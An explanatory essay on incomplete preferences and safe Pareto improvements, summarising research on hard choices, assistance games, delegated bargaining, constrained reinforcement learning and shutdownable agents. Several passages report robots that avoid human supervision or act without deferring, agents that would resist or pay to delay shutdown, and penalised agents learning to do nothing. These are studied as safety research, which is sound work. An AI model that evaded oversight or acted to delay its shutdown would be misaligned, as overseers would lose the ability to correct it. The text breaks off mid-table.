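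The argument also doesn't determine which commitment she should make. Accepting X always and Y half the time gives her +9.5 and +4 on average, which is unranked against +9 and +9 because it is better by one standard and worse by the other. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a bargaining problem remains, so the agent still needs a rule for choosing among commitments. They describe their argument as a sketch and list other gaps in it. The members might expect different offers, and an option's value can change as time runs out. It is also odd for the members to look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that this would make more sense if a designer or a training process fixed the preferences beforehand.

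### Can an optimiser find a choice hard?

Engineers often give AI systems several objectives. A self-driving car's planner may score each possible path on safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then add up the scores using weights that engineers have tuned in tests. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) argues that systems built this way cannot recognise hard choices, which are choices between unranked options. He uses the classic example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and looking after his mother. The two options weren't tied, because a slightly better chance of being useful in the war would not have settled the matter for him.

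A weighted sum always ranks two options or scores them equally, so it cannot represent a hard choice. Wang claims that listing the Pareto-optimal options doesn't identify hard choices either. Three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges are both Pareto-optimal whether a shopper is indifferent between them or cannot compare them. Preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake are also both Pareto-optimal if one objective is to have cake, though nobody finds that choice hard.

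Wang suggests an ensemble of reward models, each with slightly different weights, that ranks one option above another only when all the models agree. Suppose Lisbon rates 8 for value and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona rates 5 and 9. A model that weights the two objectives equally scores Lisbon 6.5 and Barcelona 7. Another gives value a weight of 65% and scores them 6.95 and 6.4. The models disagree, so the choice is hard, and it stays hard even if Lisbon's value rating rises to 8.2. Now add a third city with ratings of 9 and 1. It isn't Pareto-dominated, but both models rank it below Lisbon, so the agent can easily reject it.

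This is the improvements-only rule with the reward models as standards, and it works the same way as Nora's blends. It answers Wang's complaint about Pareto optimisation, but only after somebody has decided which weights are acceptable. If the range of acceptable weights is wide, the agent finds nearly everything hard, and if it is narrow, the agent may miss conflicts that people would want to settle themselves. Wang doesn't test the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

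He doubts that large language models are an exception. They can describe a choice as hard, but he regards this as role-play because they predict text and don't weigh real options. That claim is harder to defend when the system also acts on the choice, for example by booking the flights. His better reason is that people's choices seldom show whether they preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily or talked themselves into it, so a model trained on those choices has little evidence to learn the difference from.

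An agent can recognise a hard choice without resolving it. For Wang, an agent resolves a hard choice only if it comes to prefer one option by deliberating, as Sartre's student might have done by deciding what sort of person to be. He thinks no current AI can revise its own objectives in that way, and he is unsure that anyone should want it to, since its aims could then drift away from ours. He considers having the AI ask a human or pick at random instead. Asking a human suits the choice of a national policy for allocating donor livers, but not the choices a car makes in traffic. Picking at random is fine for choosing a holiday but seems wrong for the choice Sartre's student faced.

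Another possibility is Bewley's inertia, which means carrying on as before. This works only if the agent can safely keep the status quo. A liver policy can stay in force for another year while people argue about it, but a car heading for an obstacle cannot safely stay on course.

### A robot that can do nothing

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) builds a status quo into an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility but only the human knows what that utility is. Here the human works in customer service and is about to take some action $o$, such as refunding a customer at once. The robot has thought of another action $x$, such as asking for the product back first. It can carry out $x$, do nothing, or defer to her. If it defers, she either lets it carry out $x$ or switches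 it off. If the robot does nothing or is switched off, $o$ goes ahead.

If she has a single utility function and never makes mistakes, the robot can do no better than defer to her. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain of what she wants, deferring is never its best choice, because she might reject something it knows is good for her.

Benavoli and colleagues show that incomplete preferences can look like mistakes. Suppose a robot's supervisor cares about both cost and customers' goodwill, with no fixed exchange rate between them. If she is made to choose between two incomparable actions, she may weigh cost and goodwill differently each time and reverse herself. A robot that assumes her preferences are complete will treat these reversals as errors, and if it is also certain of her utility, it will avoid her supervision. Companies generally force the same kind of choice when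 they collect preference data for training language models, by asking people to pick one of two answers with no option to say they can't compare the two.

The remedy is to let her say that two actions are incomparable. The robot judges each move by both of her utilities, and she is assumed to keep $o$ unless $x$ is better. This assumption is effectively Bewley's inertia. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she makes no mistakes, neither acting at once nor doing nothing dominates deferring, and they say this essentially restores the earlier result.

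It restores less than that. When $x$ and $o$ are incomparable, she keeps $o$, so deferring has the same result as doing nothing. But acting at once isn't dominated either, so a robot that may choose any undominated move could carry out $x$ without asking her. Benavoli and colleagues write that in such cases the robot remains undecided and takes no action. This is a second use of inertia, this time by the robot, and the safety of the arrangement depends on it.

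The guarantee also depends on how the robot handles uncertainty. Suppose it thinks that, compared with $o$, action $x$ is equally likely to change the human's two utilities by +10 and −1 or by −1 and +10. She knows which and would refuse either way, so deferring gains her nothing. Acting at once has an expected gain of 4.5 on each utility. Deferring is undominated if the robot checks each possibility separately. But if it compares expected payoffs, as in the single-utility version, acting without her permission is better by both standards, by the same reasoning as in Nora's coin toss.

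In discussing shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues include the human's current instruction in the status quo, so if she has told the robot to shut down, "doing nothing" means shutting down. They then give obedience to that instruction strict priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying. This gives the robot a definite preference, so it no longer has to rely on inertia. A robot that relied on inertia, and whose status quo was to carry on with the task, would keep working unless shutting down was better by every standard.

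## Agreements between players that leave no one worse off

When Nora's standards conflict over a job, she can keep the one she has. Two countries that reject each other's proposals may have no such safe fallback. They may go to war, or one may back down, and neither knows in advance which will happen. The baseline for a no-worse-off rule is then how things would have gone without an agreement, which nobody can observe. Researchers studying safe Pareto improvements look for changes to a game that satisfy the rule whatever that baseline is.

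### A desert with oil

Such an agreement is easy to find when everyone can predict the outcome of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between Prude and Lewd, both players know that neither will cooperate. Suppose each player instructs a representative to cooperate if the other representative has the same instruction, and to defect otherwise. The representatives then cooperate, both players do better than they would have in the original game, and neither can gain by changing their own instruction.

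Oesterheld and Conitzer study a harder case in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each leaves the decision to a representative, Alice or Bob, whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Alice and Bob can each demand the desert or refrain, with or without raising an army. If both countries arm, the payoffs to Aliceland and Bobbesia are as follows.

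| | Bob demands | Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Alice demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Alice refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country arms, the payoffs are the same, except that when both make demands there is no war and each gets 1. If only one arms, it invades and gets 5, and the other gets −5. Each country is therefore better off arming, whatever the other does.

Once both countries have armed, there are two Nash equilibria, outcomes that neither side would want to depart from alone. In each, one side demands and the other refrains. But if Alice aims for the equilibrium that favours Aliceland and Bob for the one that favours Bobbesia, both demand and they go to war. The countries could agree that both will refrain, for a payoff of 1 each, but Aliceland has no reason to accept if it expects Bob to back down.

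In Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution, both countries forbid raising an army and tell Alice and Bob to treat two unarmed demands as if they were a war, worth −3 to each side. They could do this by paying their representatives according to those figures. Alice and Bob then face a game with the same numbers as the armed one, so they should play it the same way. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert unarmed. That is as bad as a war for Alice and Bob, but each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

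We can see that this helps without estimating the chance of war. If Alice and Bob would each have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, which is also an equilibrium, the chance of war would have been 1/16, and each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The gain is larger if the chance of war is higher.

The false payoff of −3 is essential because the representatives have to go on fearing a clash even though the countries no longer do. If the countries merely disarmed and let their representatives see the real payoffs, demanding would be better than refraining whatever the other side did. Both would demand and each country would get 1, which is worse for a country that would otherwise have won the desert and got 2.

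Each country's instruction must also depend on the other's, or Aliceland could arm against an unarmed neighbour. Each country can tell its representative to play the new game if the other country's instruction matches, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. A country that deviates then gets at most 0, while every outcome of the new game gives it at least 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can be made an equilibrium this way, provided that the original game would have given each player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

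Write $\Pi(G)$ for the outcome when the representatives play game $G$, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s real payoff. A new game $G'$ is a safe Pareto improvement on $G$ if, with certainty,

$$u_i(\Pi(G'))\geq u_i(\Pi(G))\quad\text{for every player } i.$$

An agent usually can't be sure of keeping a rule about results like this one. Aliceland and Bobbesia can be sure, because they know how the outcomes of the two games correspond, even though they don't know which outcome will occur.

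### How the representatives have to play

That knowledge rests on two assumptions. The first is that Alice and Bob never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some particular alternative whatever the other side does, and that removing such actions does not change how they play. The second is that they play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by renaming the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

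Both assumptions can fail. If Alice could make binding threats of her own, or expected to face Bob repeatedly, she might have reason to play a dominated action. The names of actions can also matter, because people often coordinate on whatever option stands out, and sending a leader to claim a desert may not stand out in the same way as sending an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the description of the game should include any such context, so the two games were not isomorphic. This reply defends the assumption, but it means that fewer real situations satisfy it.

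Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that representatives have no interests that conflict with their instructions. If Alice cared more about Aliceland than her pay, she would realise that an unarmed clash does no damage and would demand the desert every time. Bobbesia could then do worse than in the original game. Software representatives might be more dependable, since a public contract could fix their goals.

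Sometimes one player can make the change alone. In another of the paper's examples, two robots each choose between two projects and share a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 1's owner always gains if robot 1 steals from the resource, so robot 2 tightly restricts access, which slows both robots down. If the owner orders robot 1 not to steal, robot 2 can give it free access. The owner also tells robot 1 to value each result as it would have valued the corresponding result with stealing, so that the robots' choice of projects doesn't change.

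| Projects of robots 1 and 2 | Stealing, tight control | No stealing, free access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Both owners gain in every row. Robot 1's owner might do better still by committing it to project 2 without stealing, because robot 2's best reply would then be project 2. But the other owner may resist being pushed around, either out of a sense of fairness or to build a reputation for resisting. Neither motive gives him a reason to resist a change that makes him better off without altering the choice of projects.

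### Chicken or five dollars

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses, and if neither swerves, they crash. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, ask whether a friend of two players should let them play Chicken or give them \$5 each. The answer depends on who would swerve. Suppose the winner gets \$8 and the loser \$2, both get \$4 if both swerve, and a crash costs each of them \$2. No outcome of Chicken pays more in total than the \$10 from the fixed payments. But a driver who would have won gets \$3 less by taking the \$5, so the fixed payments aren't a safe Pareto improvement.

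Suppose the friend can double every payoff in Chicken and add \$4. The winner then gets \$20 and the loser \$8, each driver gets \$12 if both swerve, and a crash costs them nothing. The new game is isomorphic to the old one, so the drivers should play it the same way, and both do better in every outcome. The friend can choose the new game without guessing who would swerve, though someone has to provide the money.

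We can also compare two games through intermediate games. If removing a dominated action turns the first game into a second, and the second is isomorphic to a third, we can match the outcomes of the first game with those of the third. Oesterheld and Conitzer treat each game as a variable whose value is the outcome, and each assumption about a pair of games as a constraint on two variables. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good in every combination of outcomes that satisfies all the constraints.

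With arbitrary constraints, deciding this is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But for the two assumptions about Alice and Bob, and others with the same mathematical structure, a computer can efficiently find every safe improvement by combining constraints a few at a time. "At least as good" can also refer to any incomplete ranking of outcomes, so Nora could compare games by her own three standards. None of this settles the choice between Chicken and \$5 each, because the constraints don't determine who would swerve.

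### Players who expect to win

The countries had no estimate of how their representatives would play, but players who do have one may be overconfident in it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

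Each assistant is a program that can read the other's code, but this does not guarantee that the two people will meet. If each person thinks the other has probably written a program that gives in to a flat demand, both will submit flat demands and they will not meet.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can renegotiate. Each has a default program, such as the flat demand, and a rule that specifies an improvement on each bad outcome. When two of these programs interact, each computes what their defaults would do together. If both rules specify the same improvement on that outcome, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. For example, if the defaults would clash and both rules specify slot 3 instead, the two people meet then and get 1 each instead of 0.

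A player might refuse to renegotiate for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding renegotiation to a program never lowers a player's expected payoff if the player is certain that nobody will punish the addition. No punishment means that whenever no renegotiation takes place, other programs treat the new program exactly as they would treat its default. If players also prefer to renegotiate when doing so doesn't lower their expected payoff, they will all renegotiate.

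This result compares a program with the same program plus renegotiation, not a world where people can renegotiate with one where they can't. If both people know that a clash leads to slot 3, the first risks nothing by insisting on slot 1, because slot 3 and giving way are each worth 1 to them. The second can likewise insist on slot 2. If the second would have given way without renegotiation, for fear of missing the meeting, the first now gets 1 instead of 3. Aliceland and Bobbesia avoid this problem by making their representatives fear a clash as much as before.

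### Which improvement?

Renegotiation works only if both programs specify the same improvement. The first person would like a clash to lead to slot 1, and the second would like it to lead to slot 2. Aliceland and Bobbesia can disagree in the same way over the desert. In one setting that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider, players can attach any feasible payoffs to new options, so the countries could replace war with an outcome that gives 1 to each, 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia, or the reverse. Both countries prefer each of these outcomes to war, but none is a Pareto improvement on another.

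This is the second form of the impotence objection, now applied to the choice between agreements. A single agent with several permitted outcomes can pick one at random, but two players have to make the same choice, or they are left with the original game and its risk of war. As DiGiovanni and colleagues note, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggested that one player could accept whichever improvement the other demands, provided that nothing safely improves on it further. That would settle the choice, but the player who gives way might get none of the gain.

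DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, rather than a single improvement, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome in the overlap that no other outcome there improves on. The first person can accept slot 1 and everything that is no better than slot 1 for either of them, including slot 3. If the second person does the same with slot 2, the best outcome in the overlap gives each of them 1. If the second person turns out to accept slot 1, the first can still get 3.

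DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions about what others will not punish, players can guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player receives in any Pareto-optimal outcome, without lowering their own expected payoffs. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each person. A coin flip between slots 1 and 2 would give each person 2 on average, but the first person may not want to offer it, because a second person who would have accepted slot 1 could then hold out for the coin flip.

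More rounds of renegotiation may not help. Suppose each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round. Both then make tiny concessions until the end, and they finish barely above the minimum, even though every round improved on the one before.

In some games, the guaranteed minimum is no better than what the players get without an agreement. If Ana, Ben and Cleo bargain over S, A, B and C, each of them gets only 4 in at least one Pareto-optimal outcome, so the guarantee is 4 each, which they already have at S. In the full desert game, the minimum is −5, lower than the payoff from war, because invading an unarmed neighbour is Pareto-optimal (nothing else gives the invader as much). The guarantee is therefore an answer to the objection only in games where even the worst Pareto-optimal outcome is better than failing to agree. In other games, the players still need a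 bargaining solution or another rule for choosing an outcome, and they have to agree on that rule too.

### Promises that others can check

Changing what a representative wants is no use if the other side can't check it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, an earlier paper by Nathaniel Sauerberg and Caspar Oesterheld, studies commitments that people can verify afterwards. Before the real game, the players play a "token game", in which each privately writes down a word and they then reveal the words together. Each has already promised what they will do in the real game for every possible pair of words. Anyone who sees the words and the actions can tell whether the players kept their promises, at least if any coin tosses are public.

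*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets the players also promise to pay each other or to destroy some of their own gains. In one version of Chicken, both drivers get 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. If only one swerves, he loses and gets 1, while the winner gets 5. The second driver also has a dominated option that gives him 0 and the first driver 8. By promising to use this option and share the proceeds, the players can turn each payoff $v$ into $0.5v+2.5$. The winner still gets 5, but the loser gets 3, and both get 4 if both say "swerve".

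If both choose the word for "dare", each has to get −2 on average. They can arrange this by promising to crash with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. If they promised never to crash, daring would become more attractive, and they might no longer play as they would have in the original game. Aliceland and Bobbesia avoided such waste by giving their representatives false payoffs, but these players are acting for themselves, so they need a real risk of crashing.

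They may be able to sell the waste to an outsider. Suppose the dominated option is unavailable, and the drivers promise that if both dare, they will both swerve instead and pay a total of 24 to whoever holds a certain ticket. That leaves each with −9, as before. An outsider who thinks each driver has a 1/6 chance of daring values the ticket at $24/36$, or about 0.67. If the outsider pays that price, each driver gains about 0.33 whatever happens. The outsider is making an ordinary bet, which loses money unless both drivers dare.

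### How often such improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked for safe Pareto improvements in 350,000 random two-player games, with 50,000 games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. They drew each payoff independently between 0 and 1. After removing strictly dominated actions, they searched for several kinds of improvement and checked whether the players would want the same one. To measure each player's gain, they treated every remaining outcome as equally likely.

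| Method | No improvement | Only one player can gain | Same favourite | Different favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on one fixed outcome | 92.5% | 0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Change the representatives' goals | 93.6% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Token game | 91.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments | 53.7% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

In these games, the first form of the impotence objection is the more common problem. Usually there is no improvement, and the players are left with the original game. Changing the representatives' goals, as in the desert example, helps in only 6.4% of games. When it does help, the players disagree about which improvement they want in only about 3% of cases.

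Payments make improvements much more common, but they also give the players more to disagree about. In 18% of the games where a token game with payments offers an improvement, the players have different favourite improvements. In those 18%, the other player's favourite gives a player on average only 9% of his or her largest possible gain. Nash's bargaining solution would give each player 62% of that gain on average, if they could agree to use it.

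Games with random payoffs are a poor guide to real disputes such as wars and strikes, which tend to harm both sides and so may leave more room for improvement. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that both players know what each improvement is worth to the other. In practice, its worth depends on how each player expects the original game to go, and players who want a better deal have a reason to misreport their expectations.

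### Who gains and who is left out

A safe Pareto improvement can give one player the whole gain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a version of Chicken in which the first driver gets 6 for winning and the second gets 5. With payments, the best safe improvement raises the first driver's payoff from −9 to −6 in a crash, from 1 to 2 if he loses and from 3 to 3.6 if both swerve. The second driver gains nothing in any outcome, so he has no reason to sign, though he also has no Pareto ground for objecting. In a third of the random games, token games with payments could help only one of the players.

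Players also keep any advantage they would have had in the original game. If Alice would have frightened Bob into giving up the desert, Aliceland still gets it and Bobbesia still gets nothing. Gauthier's version of the Lockean proviso would rule out this baseline, because the baseline lets Aliceland keep what it gained by threatening force.

These agreements don't protect people who are not players. The few inhabitants of the desert have no payoffs in the game, though they would presumably be glad to avoid a war. In other cases outsiders benefit from the conflict. Suppose Ana's and Ben's bakeries are at risk of a price war. Ana and Ben could each hire a manager and agree to keep prices high, but pay the managers as if any clash between the two managers had been a price war. This would leave neither baker worse off, whatever the managers would have done otherwise. But Cleo, who buys her bread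 there, would have benefited from the lower prices. If the rule required that she be left no worse off too, it would forbid the contract unless the bakers compensated her.

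## How trained agents choose among permitted outcomes

An AI agent with several permitted options will take one of them even if its designers never decided how it should choose. If a rule permits S, A, B and C, something about the agent's training determines whether Ana gains, Cleo gains or everyone does. This may be the reward the agent learned to pursue, the point where its training started, randomness the designers wanted, or a habit nobody planned.

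Many agents are trained by reinforcement learning. As Knoks and Slavkovik explain in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), such an agent starts in some state, takes one of the available actions and, with some probability, moves to a new state. It then receives a number called the reward, which can be negative. By trial and error, it looks for the policy (an assignment of actions to states) with the highest expected total reward. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for each parcel and loses 1 for each minute the delivery takes. If the route through the park takes 4 minutes and the road takes 6, the robot learns to go through the park. If both take 5 minutes, the reward favors neither route, and the robot's choice may depend on which one it happened to try first.

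The experiments below are evidence about how agents choose, not about how well a Pareto rule protects people. None of them imposes a rule that no person be made worse off, and most restrict the agent in some other way or not at all.

### Choosing by reward

In constrained policy improvement, the designer states a constraint separately from the reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward that satisfies the constraint. If the constraint is that nobody may fall below S and the reward is total welfare, the agent will choose A or C and never B. But the reward may be unrelated to welfare. If the agent's owner earns most when Ben has a little more to spend, an agent rewarded for the owner's profit will choose B.

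In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) apply this approach to norms ("deontic" means concerned with obligation and permission). One of their examples is a home-care robot that reminds someone to take medication, helps them shower and makes breakfast. It gets more reward the sooner it finishes. If the only norm is that medication comes after breakfast, three of the six possible orders comply, and the robot learns the fastest of them.

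Their method handles constraints such as "with a probability of at least $\theta$, reach the goal without entering a hazard first". It starts from a policy that satisfies the constraint. In each state $s$, it then keeps only the actions $a$ for which

$$\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,x_{s'}\geq\theta,$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$, and $x_{s'}$ is the chance of meeting the constraint from there under the current policy. (If a state offers no way of meeting the constraint, every action stays available.) The agent switches to the remaining action with the highest expected reward if that improves on its current one, and it stops when no single switch helps.

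In a test with four states, the constraint required at least a 40% chance of reaching a particular state. The starting policy had a 44% chance of reaching it and an expected reward of 69.98. Two switches raised the expected reward to 71.05, the highest possible, and the chance of reaching the state to 100%.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the method ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and that no single switch can improve. Several switches together might still improve it, so the result can depend on the starting policy. In a six-state model of a robot crossing a grid, the constraint required at least an 85% chance of reaching a goal without entering a hazard, and the method stopped before reaching the best policy. The method did better when it sometimes tried permitted actions at random, but even at the best setting only 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

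These models are tiny, and their constraints concern places rather than people, so the constraints are only analogous to a Pareto rule. A no-worse-off rule could take the same form, for example by requiring a 99% chance that nobody falls below the baseline. For large groups, even that requirement may leave the agent with no permitted policy.

Knoks and Slavkovik point out that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no real justification for its choice beyond having maximised the reward. If the agent passed over Cleo by choosing A over C and she asked why, that answer might be accurate, but she would have little reason to accept it.

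### A welfare threshold

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, consider an agent that makes decisions for a whole society. Ideally, it would be "probably approximately aligned", meaning that with high probability its policy achieves close to the greatest possible social welfare. They prove that such policies exist if the agent's model of the world is accurate enough, but recognise that this condition is hard to meet.

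Their fallback is a safeguard that works with any agent, even one whose aims nobody understands. At each step, it estimates the social welfare that each action would lead to in the long run and removes the actions below a threshold. The original agent then chooses among the rest. They measure social welfare by a power mean,

$$W_q=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}.$$

With $q=1$ this is average welfare, and as $q$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the welfare of the worst-off person.

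Suppose the safeguard removes any outcome with average welfare below 3.9. It removes E, which averages 3.67, but leaves D, which averages 9. An agent that disliked Cleo could then choose D and push her below S. This safeguard protects average welfare, and therefore the total for a fixed population, but it doesn't protect each person.

If the safeguard uses the worst-off person's welfare instead, it removes both D and E and leaves the same four options as the no-worse-off rule. The two rules give the same result here only because everyone has 4 at the baseline. If Ana already had 9, as in A, and the agent considered moving to S, the safeguard would allow the move because nobody would fall below 3.9. The no-worse-off rule, with A as its baseline, would forbid it because Ana would lose 5 points.

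In either version, the agent chooses among the remaining options according to its own aims. The safeguard also depends on the estimates of welfare. If the estimates for an action are too high, the safeguard may permit that action when it should have ruled it out.

### Learning to do nothing

Designers sometimes turn a constraint into a penalty, as in the research on side effects, and a heavy penalty can make inaction the best policy. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 for each room and can't clean one without at least 2 units of disturbance. If the weight of the penalty is $\beta$, cleaning a room is worth at most

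$$10-2\beta,$$

while doing nothing is worth 0. With a weight of 4 the robot should clean, but with a weight of 6 it should stand still. A designer who raises the weight to prevent breakages may therefore lose the cleaning too.

The robot may learn to stand still even with a weight of 4. It earns the reward of 10 only when it finishes a room, and at first it moves around at random, so it disturbs things and hardly ever finishes. Standing still has therefore worked best in its experience so far, and once it stands still, it gathers no evidence that would change its policy. Some agents trained with side-effect penalties do settle into doing nothing.

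This looks like the first form of the impotence objection, but here the robot has a permitted option that is better than inaction and hasn't found it. A designer could phase in the penalty or reward partial progress to help the robot find that option, but better training can't help an agent whose rule forbids everything except inaction. For example, O'Brien and Kim's advice system gave no advice in thousands of prisoner's dilemmas because the no-worse-off rule excluded the advice.

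### Stopping at the edge of the frontier

Multiple-gradient descent, which the mathematician Jean-Antoine Désidéri described in 2012, applies a Pareto rule that protects training objectives rather than people. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a loss, which measures how badly it performs. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so ordinary training takes a small step in the opposite direction.

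With several losses $L_1,\dots,L_m$, a step that lowers one may raise another. Multiple-gradient descent looks for weights $w_i$, none of them negative and adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient

$$g=\sum_i w_i\nabla L_i$$

as short as possible. If $g$ isn't zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers every loss. If it is zero, training stops. This is a strict version of the improvements-only rule, with the current parameters as the baseline, and the baseline moves after every step.

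Consider a model with a single parameter $x$ and two losses, $(x-1)^2$ and $(x+1)^2$. The first is lowest at 1 and the second at −1. Every value from −1 to 1 is Pareto-optimal, because any move within that range lowers one loss and raises the other. The table shows where training ends if the steps are small.

| Start | Losses at the start | End | Losses at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 16 | 1 | 0 and 4 |
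| −3 | 16 and 4 | −1 | 4 and 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 and 1.44 | 0.2 | 0.64 and 1.44 |

If training starts at 3, every point on the frontier is a Pareto improvement, including 0, where both losses are 1. But training stops at 1, the first point on the frontier it reaches, which is the best for the first loss and the worst for the second. It stops there because it started on that side, not because anyone decided that the first loss mattered more.

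A designer could instead minimise the sum of the losses, which leads to 0 from any starting point. But moving from 0.2 to 0 raises the first loss from 0.64 to 1, so multiple-gradient descent would not take that step. Giving the two losses equal weight is a selection rule, and here it conflicts with the rule that no loss may rise.

Suppose a company trains a language model with two losses, one measuring unhelpful answers and the other dangerous ones. If the model starts out very helpful, training could stop at a compromise that favours helpfulness, as it stopped at 1. Both losses are averages over many users, so both could fall while some users got worse answers. The company could give every user a separate loss, but then training would stop for everybody once any one user's loss was at its minimum, because that user's gradient would be zero.

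Conflicts between two losses are less abrupt in a model with billions of parameters. Two non-zero gradients stop training only if they point in exactly opposite directions, but nearly opposite gradients can still slow it a great deal. If they are equally long and 170 degrees apart, the shortest combination is only about 9% as long as either. The guarantee also weakens in practice because engineers usually estimate gradients from small batches of data, and a step that lowers both losses on one batch may raise one of them overall.

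### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley's proposal for keeping AI systems from resisting shutdown requires an agent that has preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a run to shutdown. An agent with these preferences should have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to train one, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*.

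In a simple case, an agent moves around a small grid where it can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown. If it presses a button that delays shutdown, it has time to reach a coin worth 4. The agent plays a series of runs in grids that look the same to it. In run $i$, its reward for a coin worth $c$ is

$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $n$ is how many times it chose this length earlier in the series, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

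The fraction $c/m$ equals 1 for the smaller coin in a short run and for the larger coin in a long run, so the larger coin gives the agent no reason to prefer the long run. The other factor lowers the reward for choosing a length that the agent chose in more than half of the earlier runs. With $\lambda=0.8$, the agent earns 1 in the first run. In the second, it earns 0.89 if it repeats the same length and 1.12 if it changes. It can't plan to alternate, because it doesn't know which run it is in. Over two runs, always choosing the same length earns 1.89, while choosing each length with equal probability earns 2.01 on average.

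Two scores measure the result. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

$$-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l),$$

where $P(l)$ is the chance that it chooses length $l$. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 bit, a 90/10 split about 0.47, and always choosing the same length 0. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, on average, given the length it chose.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many such grids and tested them on new ones. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with an ordinary reward for collecting coins.

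| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that split its choices 79/21 in every grid would have a neutrality of about 0.747, so these agents were far from deterministic but still favoured one length. Cullen and colleagues were surprised that these agents were more useful. The ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on, and the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely.

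Researchers also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the problem. In 1,000 test questions, a model trained with the ordinary reward always delayed shutdown and took the larger coin. The DReST model made that choice 436 times and took the best option with the earlier shutdown 564 times. It never chose an option that was worse than another with the same shutdown time.

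The long option always offered a larger reward, by an amount that varied between questions. If the model had regarded short and long runs as equally good, it should have chosen the long run for the larger reward, so the near-even split looks more like incomplete preferences, with the two options unranked. But Cullen and colleagues count an agent as lacking a preference whenever it chooses at random, and they trained the model to choose at random. By the same definition, Nora prefers her present job to D because she always keeps it, even though she can't say which is better.

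### Paying to stay switched on

Choosing at random between lengths is a means to safety, which depends on whether the agent will give something up to change its chance of being shut down. A revised version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports a test of this with two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The following invented question has the same structure as those in the test.

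| Option | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Chance that it is late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| Delay shutdown | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 |

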